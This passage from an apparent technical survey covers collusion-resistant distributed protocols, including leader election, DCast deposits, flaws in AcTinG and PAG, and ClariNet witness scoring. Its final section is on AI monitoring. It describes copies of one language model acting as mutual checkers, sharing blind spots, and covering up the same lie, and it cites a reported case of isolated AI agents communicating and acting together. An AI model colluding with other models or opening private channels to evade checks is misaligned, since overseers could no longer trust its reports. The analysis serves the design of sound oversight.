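Proofs about coalitions also depend on how their members communicate. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) studies how agents can choose a leader fairly when each may prefer a different one. If every agent has a direct link to every other and messages can take any length of time, the paper's protocol resists coalitions of fewer than half the agents. Without cryptography, no fair protocol can resist larger ones. The paper assumes that colluders have no private channel outside the network. An early version claimed the same resistance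 for agents connected in a ring, but Yifrach and Mansour showed that the ring protocol failed. Their replacement resists coalitions only up to a size that grows with the square root of the number of agents.

### Protecting honest agents from any number of colluders

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* considers it reasonable to limit the size of coalitions because large ones are hard to coordinate. Yu and colleagues disagree, writing that viewers who download the same hacked program are "already coordinated" even if they have never met.

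They also argue that no practical protocol for sharing video can remove every gain from collusion. A group with unusually stable connections can always save effort by using a faster method among its members. Expelling the colluders doesn't help, because their friends will keep sending them the video.

Their protocol, DCast, therefore tolerates collusion but limits the harm to others. It gives each honest viewer a "safety-net guarantee" of receiving the whole video at a limited cost, however many rational viewers collude. Viewers pay deposits to one another in bandwidth. If B wants video from A:

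1. B sends A junk data equal to 2.5 blocks of video. This opens a "debt-link", which lets B borrow one block at a time.
2. A sends B a block, and B cannot use the link again until it has repaid the debt.
3. B repays with two blocks of video that A lacks, which frees the link.

If B doesn't repay, it needs a new link to borrow from A again, and that takes 2.5 blocks instead of 2. A receives two useful blocks for each one it sends, so it has a reason to lend even if its friends can supply it fairly easily. The gain from repeated loans makes up for receiving the junk. Because each deposit covers only one pair, a colluder cannot vouch for its friends to an honest viewer.

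B can return two blocks for every one it borrows because it can copy blocks. For example, it can borrow a different block from each of three viewers and then clear all three debts by sending each viewer the two blocks they lack.

With these settings, an honest viewer sends or receives at most three units of overhead data for each unit of video. Yu and colleagues ran a prototype with 180 viewers and a simulation with 10,000, and in these tests the figure was as low as 1.077.

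The guarantee assumes that the source of the video is honest and that viewers always expect the broadcast to continue for a while, since nobody would lend in a known final round. It doesn't cover malicious viewers who waste their own bandwidth to harm others. DCast also depends on goods that the recipient can check and copy. B can repay a debt in signed blocks of video, but nobody could tell from such an exchange whether B's declared cost is true.

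### Attacks on two protocols designed for colluders

AcTinG (2014) and PAG (2016) were meant to catch agents that collude to avoid forwarding data. AcTinG uses the same kind of log as PeerReview, while PAG also tries to hide the agents' messages from their checkers. In *Duck Attack on Accountable Distributed Systems*, Kumar, Lauradoux and Lafourcade (2017) found that both protocols mistakenly treated the hash of a message as evidence that an agent had the message itself, although an accomplice can supply the hash alone. Two colluding agents could therefore keep records that satisfied the protocol while sending the data late or, in PAG, not at all.

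A full audit in AcTinG would have revealed the missing data. Audits were chosen at random to keep agents uncertain, but agents could still predict when an audit would take place and fill the gaps in time.

For AcTinG, Kumar and colleagues propose a random number generator like the one in CSAR, whose future outputs nobody else can predict. They also make the hash of each log entry depend on the full text of earlier messages, so that colluders lose more than they gain by postponing the data. Creating a log of 100 entries took 64 times as long when each entry depended on all earlier ones, and about a quarter longer when each depended on only one earlier message. The faster version protects the log only if an agent rarely receives two messages in a row from the same sender. Kumar and colleagues call the repair a sketch and offer no proof that it works. They found further flaws in PAG and did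 not try to repair it.

They also say that PeerReview does not consider colluding agents. This is slightly unfair, because PeerReview's guarantee covers colluders whose faults affect a correct agent, though it does not cover data that two colluders fail to send each other.

### Witnesses in a dishonest majority

Robie and Yoon (2025) claim in *CLARINET* that honest agents can learn whom to distrust even when most of the network is malicious. In their protocol, ClariNet, each message passes through a witness, a third agent that signs and records it. Unlike PeerReview, ClariNet lets a message through even if the sender's signature is invalid. A receiver could then invent a message with a bad signature and blame the sender, or a sender could use a bad signature to deny a message later. The witness's record is meant to settle such disputes.

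Agents score each other by dividing good marks by total marks, and everyone starts at 1/1. Correct behaviour adds one to both numbers. When an agent cannot tell which of two others cheated, it gives both a weak penalty, which adds one to their total marks. An agent that certainly cheated gets a strong penalty, which adds three to its total marks.

Suppose a witness corrupts the sender's signature before passing a message on. The receiver can't tell whether the sender or the witness did it, so it lowers both scores to 1/2. It then sends the sender a hash of what arrived and the witness's signature. The sender sees that the witness signed something different from what the sender gave it, and lowers the witness's score to 1/4. If the witness later gives the sender a truthful account, the sender can forward it to the receiver, which then has two conflicting statements from the witness. The receiver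 replaces its weak penalty on the witness with a strong one, so both honest agents rate the witness at 1/4.

Each agent here relies on its own records, so a malicious majority cannot outvote an honest agent. Robie and Yoon prove that when one of the three parties to a message is malicious, the honest ones never give each other a harsher penalty than they give the culprit. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 agents, honest agents had higher average scores than malicious ones even when 90% of agents were malicious. The gap narrowed as the malicious share grew, partly because the few honest agents received more of the mistaken penalties.

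These results assume that malicious agents may alter messages but still deliver them, and that agents keep the same identities long enough to build up a record. The simulated agents also misbehaved at random rather than planning their lies. If they behaved well for the first 90% of a run, nearly all finished with perfect scores.

Scores also help only with future dealings. If the sender and the witness collude, they outnumber the receiver two to one, and the receiver has no recourse. ClariNet can therefore help an agent choose its next witness in a mostly dishonest network, but it can't guarantee a fair result in any particular dispute.

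### Copies of one AI model

A company might use three copies of a language model to check the reports of a fourth. If a blind spot makes the model miss 30% of false reports, the copies will tend to miss the same ones, so the chance that all three miss a false report will be close to 30%, rather than the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. Different instructions or random seeds may change some answers, but they do not add knowledge that the model lacks.

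The company can measure this overlap by planting errors. If two checkers each miss 30% of the planted errors and fail independently, about 9% will get past both. If 25% get past both, the second checker has reduced the share of missed errors only from 30% to 25%.

Shared blind spots matter less when the check is an exact calculation. EigenAI's verifiers deliberately run the same model as the operator, because they only need to check whether the outputs match. Their interests must still be independent of the operator's, since verifiers that belong to the operator could all report a match without running anything.

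A bounty gives an agent no incentive to expose another agent with the same owner, because the owner would receive the bounty but also pay the larger fine. The bank therefore has to know who owns each agent and choose checkers with different owners.

Copies of one model that work for different owners have separate stakes, but they resemble the viewers with the same hacked program. A weakness in the model, or a text that manipulates it, could lead all of them to cover up the same lie without prior agreement. Supposedly isolated agents can also communicate and act together, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that some had done so. A proof that colluders cannot gain without a private channel does not apply to agents that find one.
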